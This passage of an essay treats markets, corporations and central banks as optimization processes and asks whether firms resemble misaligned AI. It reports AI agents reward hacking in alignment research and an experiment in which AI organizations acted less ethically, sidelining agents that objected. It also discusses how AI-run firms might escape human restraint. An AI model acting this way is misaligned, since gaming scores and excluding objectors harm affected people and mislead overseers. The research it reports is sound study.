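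Wentworth's example is a supply chain in which one company turns natural gas into ethylene, a second turns the ethylene into polyethylene, and a third turns the polyethylene into plastic food boxes. A company that maximizes its profit keeps buying its input until one more unit costs exactly as much as it brings in. So for each company:

$\text{price of input} = \text{price of output} \times \text{extra output from one more unit of input}$

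Suppose a box sells for 20 cents and one more kilogram of polyethylene makes 10 more boxes. A kilogram of polyethylene is then worth \$2. If a kilogram of ethylene yields 0.9 kilograms of polyethylene, it is worth \$1.80, and if a kilogram of gas yields half a kilogram of ethylene, it is worth 90 cents. When shoppers become willing to pay 30 cents a box, the kilogram of gas becomes worth \$1.35. The gas company can respond by producing more, even if nobody there has heard of the boxes.

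The correspondence is exact only in equilibrium. Wentworth describes a market whose prices are still adjusting as an unusual variant of gradient descent, a method that improves something through many small steps, each in the direction that looks best locally. He also said he no longer knew how to extend his derivation to supply chains where an intermediate product has several uses, though he was confident that somebody could. *Price recursion is the rational theory of reward* gives a rule for goods with several buyers, which is to move output towards those who value an additional unit most. In equilibrium, all buyers of a good from the same source value the last unit equally.

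Engineers who train a neural network choose how to measure its error. In the supply chain, the calculation starts from what shoppers will pay for a box, which depends on both how much money they have and how much they want one.

### One allocation, two scores

The welfare theorem doesn't provide the preference ordering that Yudkowsky's measure needs, because Pareto efficiency leaves most outcomes unranked. Suppose four firms each get one of four machines, and all of them rank the machines in the same order. If no money changes hands, all 24 ways of handing out the machines (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) are Pareto-efficient, because one firm can get a better machine only if another gets a worse one.

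Money makes it possible to rank the allocations by total willingness to pay. A firm that values a machine more than its owner does can buy it, and both gain. For example, suppose the firms are water companies, each serving one town, and the machines are pumps with capacities of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The companies' offers depend on what their customers can afford:

| Company | Town's need for water | Offer per unit of capacity | Pump it gets through trade |
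|---|---|---|---|
| A | greatest | \$10 | 1 |
| B | second | \$40 | 8 |
| C | third | \$20 | 2 |
| D | least | \$30 | 4 |

The companies value this allocation at \$490 in total, more than any of the other 23. If all 24 would be equally likely without trade, it scores $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6 bits, the highest possible score.

We can also rank the same 24 allocations by need. One allocation is better than another if its largest pump goes to a needier town. If the same town gets the largest pump in both, we compare the second-largest, and so on. The six allocations that give A the largest pump all beat the market's. Six more give it to B, and the market's is the worst of those, because D gets the second-largest pump and A the smallest. The market's allocation therefore ranks twelfth. Twelve is half of 24, so it scores 1 bit. Handing out the pumps by lottery would score about 1.3 bits on average.

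If the companies' offers had followed need instead, with A offering the most and D the least, trade would have scored 4.6 bits by both need and willingness to pay. If wealth had been in exactly the reverse order of need, trade would have scored 4.6 bits by willingness to pay and zero by need. Trading works the same way in all three cases, which differ only in how money is distributed.

Under standard assumptions, a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's well-being, with more weight on people for whom an extra dollar adds less to their well-being. If a 1% rise in spending benefits everyone equally, the weights are proportional to spending, so someone who spends ten times as much gets ten times the weight.

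The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects to how markets weight people's preferences in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay on whether anyone could have planned the Soviet economy optimally. Markets respond to demand backed by money, which economists call effective demand. Shalizi writes that this makes "the whims of the rich matter more than the needs of the poor". In his most extreme case, poor people starve while the market counts as efficient, because richer people who want bigger meals can outbid them for the food. He blames exchange combined with gross inequality, not exchange itself, and thinks markets would be a much better guide to need if people had roughly comparable amounts to spend.

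The Institute's writers worried that an AI might be very good at reaching a goal that its makers hadn't meant to give it. In the pump example, the process finds the allocation with the highest offers as well as any process could, but it is no better than a lottery at getting water to the neediest town. Nobody has to intend this, since all four companies may sincerely want to supply their own towns, and no participant has the preference ordering that the result maximizes. So an optimization process can be misaligned, in the sense of steering towards something other than what people need, without any agent having the goal it steers towards.

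The wealth-weighted ordering also seems to pass Yudkowsky's test of predictive benefit. If two diseases are equally common, serious and hard to treat, this ordering predicts that private companies will do more research on the one whose patients have more money, while an ordering by need predicts no difference.

### Does a market have preferences of its own?

One reply is that this treats a market too much like a person. In a response to the economist Bryan Caplan, published on Caplan's blog (Caplan, 2017), Yudkowsky argued that the political left "holds markets to the same standards as human beings". Someone who offers a friend very little for a day's work expresses a judgement about the friend, but a low market wage is only the point at which supply meets demand, and nobody has decided that the worker deserves no more.

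This is a good reason not to blame a price, but it doesn't make the outcome harmless. Yudkowsky chose his wording partly because it doesn't mention wanting, so one can use it to ask where a market steers resources without blaming the market.

A more technical reply is that markets don't have consistent preferences at all. Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* reconstructs an argument between the two men about this. Wentworth's position is that a market of rational traders doesn't add up to a rational agent. The dialogue's example has two traders, Alice and Bob, who deal in peppers and mushrooms. Alice gains twice as much from a small percentage increase in her peppers as from the same increase in her mushrooms, and Bob is the other way round. One mushroom costs three peppers. (A slip in the dialogue's calculus swaps the proportions of the two goods that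 Alice and Bob would hold at this price, so the figures below are corrected ones.)

Suppose an outsider offers the market 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, she gains from the trade and accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, he would lose and refuses. The market price is the same in both cases. So prices alone aren't enough to predict which trades the market will accept, and no single utility function over peppers and mushrooms describes its behaviour.

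Soares replied that one should look for preferences over who gets what, not over total quantities. Wentworth answered that the market would still turn down certain gains. Suppose one deal takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, while another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, although the two deals together would leave them with two extra peppers. Soares thought that sufficiently smart traders would accept both deals and split the peppers. Wentworth said this changed his mind somewhat, but maintained that real markets are full of people who coordinate badly.

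Wentworth later went further in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with a co-author named David. It argues that traders who can write contracts tend to turn their market into something closer to a single utility maximizer. In its example, John (Wentworth) and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. They can do better by agreeing to give up these vetoes with certain probabilities, chosen so that anchovy comes up as often as before. They then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which they both prefer.

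The argument assumes that the traders have the same beliefs about future offers and that bargaining doesn't break down, and it requires many contracts. Shalizi observes in *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*, a note he calls "seriously underbaked", that the standard guarantee of equilibrium requires a market for every possible contingency. He suspects that this replaces one planner who has an insoluble knowledge problem with a huge number of traders who face unbearable transaction costs. Real markets probably fall somewhere between a collection of separate traders and a single agent.

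Better contracts wouldn't help company A much. People sign contracts that improve on what they already have, so contracts can eliminate waste but don't tend to even out wealth. The technical reply does show that a market lacks the fixed goal of the Institute's imagined AI. The market's preference ordering changes whenever money changes hands, and because trade makes some people richer, it partly determines the market's future target. But at any given time, the existing distribution of wealth is enough to send the largest pump to B.

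### Could a planner do better?

If the market's ordering is the problem, an obvious solution is to write down a better one and compute the best allocation directly. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming, a method for problems of this kind, and Shalizi asks whether it could have run a whole economy. For a problem with $n$ quantities to choose, $m$ constraints and a tolerated error of $\epsilon$, he gives the number of arithmetic steps as proportional to:

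$(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log \frac{1}{\epsilon}$

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of quantities, a problem 1,000 times larger takes about 30 billion times as long to solve. In 1983 the Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products, and Shalizi generously assumes that a computer could plan for that many in one second. A coat in Smolensk is no use to a buyer in Moscow, so the plan has to list each product separately for each place. With only a thousand places, the calculation would take about a thousand years. Accepting a less accurate answer would hardly shorten it, because the calculation time depends only on the logarithm of the permitted error.

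It doesn't help either if the planners set only the prices and leave the rest to firms and households, since nobody knows an easier way to compute the best prices than to compute the best plan. The planners could split the problem among many computers that mostly ignore one another, but Shalizi notes that each would then be very much like a firm. Trade between pairs of people can approach an equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to $n^2 \log (1/\epsilon)$, which is far faster. However, this is a market rather than a plan, and the result depends on the order in which people happen to trade.

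Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years now looks too pessimistic. In 2019, computer scientists published a method for solving linear programs that lowers the exponent from 3.5 to about 2.37. With his other assumptions unchanged, this would cut the time to about five months, though the method relies on ways of multiplying matrices that are impractical on real computers. Hardware has also improved since 2012.

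Faster computers wouldn't solve the other problems of planning. Managers lie to planners about what their factories can produce. Many activities have fixed costs, such as the fuel and crew for a flight that may be nearly empty, and no general method can optimize efficiently with such costs. Fixed costs also undermine the usual case for markets, because they lead to monopolies. Above all, planners need an objective, so somebody has to decide how many towels a nappy is worth, and do the same for millions of other goods. A single firm can aim for profit, but Shalizi points out that it makes no sense for a whole economy to do so, because it would be maximizing claims on itself. Citizens could vote on summaries of rival plans, but officials would still have to fill in the details, which also depend on values.

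Planners who replace the market also replace its wealth-weighted ordering with their own preferences, which may be no closer to what people need. Shalizi values markets because they give producers quick feedback on what sells. This is a strong argument against planning everything, but a weak one against correcting particular outcomes. Anybody can check 24 allocations of pumps by hand, but agreeing on what counts as need is difficult. Shalizi accepts planning within limited areas and recommends public provision for some goods. He thinks a bureaucracy or even a thoroughly democratic state can be "just as much of a cold monster as the market", so he doesn't expect the alternatives to treat people reliably better.

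## Corporations: are they already superhuman optimizers?

A corporation resembles the Institute's imagined AI more closely than a market does. It has a legal identity, managers who make plans, and usually a measurable aim, profit. It can also do things that no single person could, such as build an airliner. Writers in and around the Institute have argued since 2007 about whether this makes corporations an existing example of the danger or only a loose analogy.

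### How much selection does for a firm

Yudkowsky considers firms in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the post that uses Price's equation. He grants that firms compete, sometimes die and occasionally spin off new firms, but argues that new firms don't inherit traits faithfully enough for the effects of selection to build up. Much of a firm's character comes from a few senior people, and a chief executive can't divide in two like a bacterium. If firms don't much resemble their great-great-grandparents, any selection that happened more than about four generations ago has left no trace. Cells, by contrast, copy DNA so accurately that a small advantage can build up over hundreds of generations. He guesses that even if firms had copied themselves perfectly, they would have had time for at most ten generations.

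Bankruptcy makes competent firms more common among the survivors, but it contributes very few bits of the information that specifies what those firms are like. If one start-up in 16 survives, bankruptcy contributes 4 bits. Yudkowsky thought that complex features of firms take hundreds of bits to specify, and that people supply nearly all of those bits by thinking.

In the comments, George Weinberg pointed out that firms copy one another's successful ideas without anything like reproduction. Another reader answered that they copy very slowly. W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted statistical quality control to American manufacturers from the 1930s, but few of them had adopted it even by the late 1980s. A third reader, citing Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, suggested that selection acts on business plans instead of firms, though someone replied that people probably copy business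 plans too inaccurately for that to work. Another commenter noted that firms also pass on documents and computer programs, which are digital, though in 2007 these were a small part of what made a firm work.

Yudkowsky's argument explains where a firm's good design comes from, but not how powerful the firm is. His measure of optimization power doesn't depend on the method used, so 300 bits from a firm's engineers count the same as 300 bits from evolution. The argument does make it unlikely that competition has turned firms into complex predators that nobody designed.

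### The case that firms are unfriendly now

In *The UFAI among us* (2011; "UFAI" means unfriendly AI), Phil Goetz told LessWrong readers that they probably already belonged to an AI that uses people as components. He thought firms were badly designed AIs, like those of the 1970s. In his view, firms pass orders down a hierarchy well, pass information up it poorly, and are even worse at combining many small pieces of evidence.

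Goetz also argued that firms have values of their own. Suppose Joe works for Apple, wants more money for himself, and would rather give to Amnesty International than to Apple. If Apple carried out its employees' wishes, it would give its money to Joe and Amnesty. Instead, it tries to make money for itself, so its value has the same form as Joe's but concerns the firm.

One reader replied that "make money for Apple" means "make money for Apple's shareholders", who chose that goal when they invested. Another thought that founders who wanted cheese would have built a firm with that goal. By explaining where the goal came from, these replies make it less mysterious than Goetz suggested. But Apple's behaviour is still far easier to predict from that goal than from Joe's wishes, and the goal leaves out most of the people Apple's decisions affect.

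Yudkowsky objected in the comments that people "of a certain political bent" call corporations unfriendly AIs (UFAIs) but don't say the same of governments and religions. He thought they were diverting effort from a neglected global risk to an old political quarrel. A reader who considered the corporation "a great example of a non-biological, non-software optimization process" was surprised that Yudkowsky saw no significant difference between corporations, governments and religions. Goetz admitted that he had used "UFAI" more for its emotional impact than for its accuracy.

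Yudkowsky complained that the idea was applied selectively, and a year later the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers applied it more widely. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, Kuipers (2012) puts companies in one "genus" with non-profits, unions, governments and churches. He uses a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation does both. It keeps some of its knowledge in databases and most of it in the minds of its staff, and it draws conclusions through its business procedures. As evidence that a large firm is a separate agent from its leaders, Kuipers points out that Apple got rid of its co-founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985.

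Kuipers lists several ways in which firms differ from people:

- They can't feel pain, shame or guilt, so they have no conscience.
- They have no fixed lifespan, so they can benefit from compound interest for far longer than a person can.
- They can split, merge, own one another and hide behind dummy companies.
- Competition leaves them with a drive to survive.

The last of these needn't conflict with the 2007 post, because a survival drive can be simple. Firms that run out of money disappear, and a few bits of selection are enough to leave mostly firms that guard against this. A little selection can have a large effect without producing any design, as with the self-copying machines whose limiting circuit breaks.

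Kuipers thought the risk of a takeover by AI was very small. He worried more that people would lose control of laws and elections to corporations, which he said would mean subjugation rather than extinction, as with chickens and dairy cows. That comparison is reassuring only while firms need human workers and customers. Kuipers didn't think this loss of control was inevitable. American courts let directors consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify it by the shareholders' long-term interests, so a company can legally behave like a good neighbour.

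The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang brought the argument to a much larger audience. Chiang (2017), *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang had found it odd that such an AI could outthink humanity but never consider whether its plan was a good idea, until it struck him that corporations are already machines with "a complete lack of insight". The people who run them are capable of insight, he argued, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

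Chiang's examples are far less serious than the end of the world. Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang was more concerned about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence. He thought technologists expected an AI to pursue its goals without restraint because they themselves behaved that way.

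### Same category, different danger

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Chiang in January 2018 in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed with more of Chiang's essay than this title suggests. He wrote that evolution optimizes for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for electability. He thought "non-human optimizers" was a natural category that included both modern corporations and future superintelligences. He argued that because Facebook consists of people who know that offline friendships are valuable, the company in a sense knows this too, but has no incentive to act on it. He expected a superintelligence to understand human values and ignore them in much the same way.

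Alexander rejected the inference drawn from corporations' resemblance to superintelligent AI. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will therefore never build one. He also thought Chiang had the history wrong. Concern about AI came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, who Alexander thought was then living in Chicago, before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up, so the billionaires' habits can't explain where the idea came from.

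Commenters noticed that Alexander didn't try to show how dangerous either kind of optimizer is. Several thought he had misread an essay about capitalism as one about AI, but Chiang does say in it that the technologists' fears don't necessarily reflect a real threat, so Alexander was responding to a claim Chiang made. Another reader connected the two concerns, arguing that the organizations most likely to build a self-improving AI are companies that aim mainly to make money, so making companies behave better is partly a way to make AI safer.

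Yudkowsky was harsher about the comparison in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page for Arbital, an online encyclopedia project of the mid-2010s. The page calls it derailing to argue that "corporations are the real danger" without first showing that superintelligences are harmless or very unlikely. It also rejects the opposite argument, that superintelligence must be tolerable because corporations are. Both objections are fair, but neither applies to someone who thinks firms and AIs are both dangerous, to different degrees and for partly different reasons.

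### Do a firm's computers count as part of it?

Most of these comparisons treat a firm as a group of people. Sebastian Benthall's *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* (2012) also includes the group's computers. Benthall argued that organizations defined this way already satisfy the Institute's premises. Economists model them as having preferences, they have a lot of optimization power, and they can improve their own thinking by buying hardware, hiring analysts and paying for AI research. By his argument, the Institute should worry about any of them whose motives are very unlike ours.

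Benthall had discussed this with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, and quotes his answer. Muehlhauser used "superhuman intelligence" to mean an agent at least as good as humans at just about every skill people use to achieve their goals, including social manipulation and composing music. He said an organization might be better than most people at drilling for oil, but none was better at everything. He added that organizations are made up of people, whose brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

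Benthall replied that only skills relevant to an organization's goals should count, so an oil company doesn't need to write symphonies. He also pointed out that many organizations already own warehouses full of computers.

Muehlhauser's standard for versatility is stricter than the argument about danger requires. A system that could take control of the world's food supply would be dangerous even if it composed music badly. But versatility does matter in a conflict, because opponents can exploit a narrow system's weaknesses. Benthall's point about warehouses was weaker in 2012 than it is now. Firms' computers stored records and did calculations, but people still made nearly all the difficult judgements, so the size of the human brain still limited how well firms could make them.

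In the comments, somebody objected that organizations suffer from severe diminishing returns as they grow. Someone replied, "Yet they rule the world anyway". A long argument followed about whether all distributed systems have this problem. One participant described a database spread over many machines, with an index to find each item and further indexes to find the indexes. For $n$ items, the total work grows roughly as $n \log n$, only slightly faster than the amount of data, so the system could exhaust the planet's resources before it became too slow. The participant conceded that many tasks are harder to divide than searching records.

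### Aeroplanes and Go

Yudkowsky's first test on his Arbital page is also whether a task divides neatly. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than enter its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. Yudkowsky thought corporate strategy was more like Go than aircraft design. Companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executive.

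His measure helps explain the difference. Suppose 1,000 employees each suggest one move, and the company picks the best. The result is roughly the best of 1,000 tries, which is worth about 10 bits compared with one employee's suggestion. Doubling the staff adds 1 bit. Now suppose each employee works on a separate part of an aeroplane and finds the best of eight possible designs. If the parts don't affect one another, each person contributes 3 bits and the aeroplane scores 3,000. Doubling the staff and the number of parts adds another 3,000.

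Both figures are too generous. Somebody has to recognize the best move among 1,000 suggestions, which may be as hard as thinking of it, and the parts of a real aeroplane have to fit together. Still, the example shows why a company can be superhuman at one job and ordinary at another. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* makes a similar distinction using Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality). Corporations come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserved even that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any present group of people.

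Researchers can now test the same distinction on teams of AI agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, all with the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent.

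So AI teams have the same weakness as human ones, and may have it more severely, since a company playing Go could at least fall back on its best player. The result depends partly on the fixed budget, because a team had to split among its members what a single agent could spend on one line of thought. A company that hires more people doesn't normally make its existing staff think less. Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to lower performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task correctly, so a team may add less on any given task as models improve.

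Communication is part of the problem, because the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the team. Eight agents can form 28 pairs, and 32 can form 496. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of one to 32 agents write web applications. Each agent had to process the least text, measured in tokens, in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. This doesn't make eight the ideal size for an AI company, because an agent that processes less text isn't necessarily more useful, and the figures don't measure the quality of the software.

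A firm that runs on AI can also give one mind more computing power, whereas a human company can't enlarge its best strategist's brain. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) imagines Google spending \$100 billion a year on computation for a single AI chief executive, which could simulate the next three years of a market before choosing a strategy. Patel gave the essay as a whole only a 25% chance of being roughly right. But the Go example has already changed, because a company that wanted to win at Go today would run a program that could beat every human player.

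### Efficiency

Yudkowsky's second test is efficiency, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines relative to an observer. An agent is epistemically efficient if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient if you can't think of a better strategy for achieving its goals than the one it chooses. A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player. If one of its moves looks like a mistake, the player should assume they have misunderstood it.

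Nobody treats companies this way. When a company fires a chief executive whom investors had considered a mistake for years, its share price often jumps. The investors couldn't profit from correcting the mistake, so it continued. The share price may be an efficient estimate of the value of a company that keeps doing stupid things. Yudkowsky adds that if companies were instrumentally efficient, a buyer could get the best nuclear power plant anybody can imagine just by writing a good enough contract.

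His conclusion that corporations are not superintelligences follows from his definition. A commenter on the page asked why that should matter, since few arguments about the danger of AI depend on its being better than people in every way, and the safety problem doesn't seem to change in kind once it is. The commenter thought it reasonable to discuss a "value alignment problem for organizations". Many of its solutions might also work for AI, though the AI problem was much more important. The commenter also suggested that people might think about AI more clearly if they pictured an idealized corporation instead of an idealized human.

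A reply defended efficiency as one of several compact ways to separate important superintelligences from "much weaker objects like corporations". Efficiency does separate them, but it also excludes things that Yudkowsky considered powerful, such as natural selection. Any engineer can see how to improve the human retina, so natural selection is not instrumentally efficient, yet it can still drive a species to extinction. Efficiency is useful for predicting that you won't outwit something, but inefficient things can still hurt you, as when a company that makes foolish mistakes about its own profits poisons a river.

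Replacing staff with AI would make a firm more efficient only where the AI's judgement was better than the staff's. It wouldn't automatically remove mistakes caused by how the firm is organized, such as leaving a bad executive in charge.

### Speed and self-improvement

Companies can do many things at once, but they don't think faster than the people in them. A thousand employees can read a thousand contracts in the time one employee takes to read one, but they can't decide on a merger a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky thought a fast AI would therefore have a decisive advantage, because it could act before people or companies had time to react.

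An AI workforce has faster members, but the same principle applies. Wu and colleagues organized their agents like a surgical team, with specialists that communicate mostly through a coordinator. The software was about as good as that of competing systems and used a similar number of tokens, but it took longer to produce. An AI firm might therefore be slower than a single AI but still much faster than a human firm when it doesn't have to wait for human approval.

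The Arbital page argues that corporations are limited in how far they can improve themselves because they can't redesign their employees' brains. When companies try to improve how they think, they tend to produce bureaucracy, not "genetic engineering of better executives". Hardly any have set up internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of indifference, and suspected that the results would embarrass overconfident managers.

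A reader of Goetz's post made the best case that companies do improve themselves recursively, with each round taking about ten years. The reader argued that companies change both how they work and how they change, and that a modern company put in the 1950s, with 1950s technology but modern methods, would soon outmanoeuvre its competitors. Others answered that ten years is far too slow to call an explosion, and that much inside a company resists improvement. Whichever side is right about human firms, the speed of improvement depends on who does the work.

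In April 2026, Anthropic assigned a group of its own AI agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a small-scale version of people supervising an AI cleverer than themselves. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that the agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports that they recovered 97% of the performance gap, roughly the difference between what the strong model learns from a weak supervisor and what it could learn from a perfect one. The agents also found ways to reward hack, or get a high score without doing what the task intended.

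This is a single problem whose score a computer can calculate, so the result doesn't show that the agents could run a whole research programme. But they worked for the company that made them, on a question about how to train models. Yudkowsky objected that a company can't improve the minds it consists of, and this company's AI workers were helping it do that.

AI staff also undermine his 2007 argument about inheritance. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best companies don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answered that companies are made of people, and people can't be copied. If the staff are software, a company can copy an engineer, a successful team or an entire organization, with everything its members have learned. The copying could be at least as accurate as that of DNA.

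If such firms varied and replaced one another quickly, selection could add much more than a handful of bits. At one generation a week, the 768 generations in Yudkowsky's gene example would take about 15 years. But selection needs variation as well as exact copying, and firms that all run on the same model may vary too little for selection to change much. Planning will probably be faster than selection for as long as designers can plan improvements. Selection may matter more for simple traits that nobody plans, such as a tendency to hold on to resources.

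### When the staff object

Yudkowsky also argues that companies rarely act as a single agent. An executive may give up a profitable scheme for fear of prison or for other personal reasons. Even a tobacco company is made up of people who would object if it started turning everyone into paperclips. An AI, by contrast, could run many copies of itself that cooperated perfectly.

Patel expects something similar inside an automated firm. Copies of one AI manager could handle every product, review and negotiation, and none would be pursuing a career of its own. But Patel thinks the conflict between managers and owners would get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the company while the shareholders knew as little as they do now.

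Removing private interests could make a firm more honest, since nobody would be embezzling, but it could also remove the people who refuse to go along with something harmful. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether AI staff would refuse in their place. They built a business consultancy and a software team from AI agents and gave them 12 tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting jobs based on real cases that American regulators had brought against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted more profit; in the real case, a lender had pursued it through discriminatory loans. In the two software tasks, the agents had to recommend news articles, some of them false, that would attract many views, or decide cheaply which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

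When both ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better on the business goals than a single agent but followed Anthropic's published ethical guidelines for the model less closely. An AI judge scored the consulting proposals, and human raters who didn't know which system had written each one agreed with the judge on the direction of the results. The raters gave the organizations' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. Refusals explained only about a fifth of the difference in the judge's scores.

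The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, managers divided the work into narrow jobs, so an agent that had only to produce a financial projection didn't consider whether the whole plan was legal or decent. Second, when some agents objected by email, the others ignored them, carried on, and then stopped including them in the conversation. In one software project, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

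This resembles what Alexander said about Facebook, whose employees know things that the company has no incentive to use. But in the experiment nobody had designed the incentives to exclude objectors. The gap also depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with the newer Opus 4.5. The table shows the organizations' scores minus those of single agents, where each score ranges from 0 to 1.

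| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

In the consulting and sepsis treatment tasks, better training nearly removed the ethical gap, along with most of the business advantage. In the news task, the newer model behaved better both alone and in an organization, but the gap between the two settings stayed the same. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, though one scored low on ethics even when working alone, and the other had trouble working in a team at all. So an organization of well-behaved AIs isn't guaranteed to behave well, but it doesn't always behave worse than the AIs do alone.

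### Restraint by rivals and law

The last difference is that every corporation deals with rivals, larger alliances, governments, customers and public opinion, all made up of people who think about as fast as its own staff. Yudkowsky notes that much of the pressure falls on individuals. A company might profit from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the people who arranged it would risk prison and receive only part of the benefit. A superintelligence far enough ahead wouldn't need to bargain with anybody.

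Kuipers was less confident that the law restrains firms, because they spend money to influence it and may treat fines as a cost of doing business. He also relied on social pressure, which works by making people feel ashamed. A corporation can't feel shame, although its managers can. Chiang thought that regulators had left internet companies almost entirely alone. These weaknesses let firms escape some restraints, but firms still can't ignore all of them at once.

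Replacing most of a corporation's staff with AI would weaken the restraints that depend on individual people. A court can't imprison a model, and it has no pension or local reputation to lose. The law could still punish the remaining directors, but they might not know what thousands of agents had done in their name. There would also be fewer employees who could go on strike or tell a journalist what they had seen.

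Rivals might restrain such a firm for longer, because a company with excellent AI doesn't have a superintelligence's advantage if its competitors and the government can use AI that is nearly as good. Patel considers whether the first fully automated firm would take over the whole economy. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because it is often cheaper to organize work internally than to keep making deals with outsiders. If AI makes internal coordination much cheaper, firms should grow. But Patel, again following Branwen, thinks that a very large firm still needs outside profits and losses to find out whether its plans are good, and that one without competitors might drift away from what customers want. Such competition would limit what one AI-run firm could do alone, though not necessarily what many could do together.

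## A central bank: measuring what an institution achieves

Many central banks have a public numerical target, which makes Yudkowsky's measure easier to apply to them than to a company or a market. The Institute's early writers didn't attempt this, and the calculations below, which use the Bank of England, are only an illustration.

A central bank influences inflation mainly by setting a short-term interest rate. When the rate goes up, people and firms borrow and spend less, and prices tend to rise more slowly. A 1998 law requires the UK Treasury to define price stability (EconoTimes, *U.K. Treasury Publishes Bank of England's 2026 Policy Remit*, 2026). In October 2026 the chancellor kept the target at 2% a year on the consumer prices index (CPI) (Financial News, *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC with CPI at 3.1%*, 2026). If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below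 the target, the governor of the Bank of England has to write to the chancellor to explain why. The two exchanged letters about CPI inflation in September 2026 (Bank of England, *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation*, 2026). The range from 1% to 3% can therefore serve as a tolerance band, although the official target is 2%.

The Bank's record has got much worse. Annual average inflation was within a point of the target in every year from 1997 to 2006, but in only five of the ten years from 2016 to 2025. (Until late 2003 the target was 2.5% on a different index.) It was slightly below that range in 2016 and 2020, and above it in 2022, 2023 and 2025. Prices rose by 3.6% in the year to October 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026).

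### Scoring ten years

Suppose that inflation stays in the band in 8 years out of 10, and that we rank ten-year records by their number of good years. Suppose also that each year would have had a 25% chance of being a good one without the bank, whatever happened in the other years. Then the probability of a record at least this good, with 8, 9 or 10 good years, is:

$p = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.25^k \times 0.75^{10-k} \approx 0.00042$

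By Yudkowsky's formula, this record is worth 11.2 bits. But if inflation was falling everywhere, each year might have had a 60% chance of being good anyway. The probability of such a record is then about 0.17, and the record is worth only 2.6 bits.

The table gives the scores for this imaginary record and for the Bank's two real ones.

| Record | Good years | Bits, if the chance was 25% | Bits, if the chance was 60% |
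|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bank | 8 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
| Bank of England, 1997–2006 | 10 | 20.0 | 7.4 |
| Bank of England, 2016–2025 | 5 | 3.7 | 0.3 |

If we use the same baseline for both decades, the Bank seems to have lost most of its optimization power. It may have made more mistakes in the second decade, but it also had to deal with a pandemic and a huge rise in energy prices. If the baseline doesn't account for such events, we mistake their effects for weakness in the Bank.

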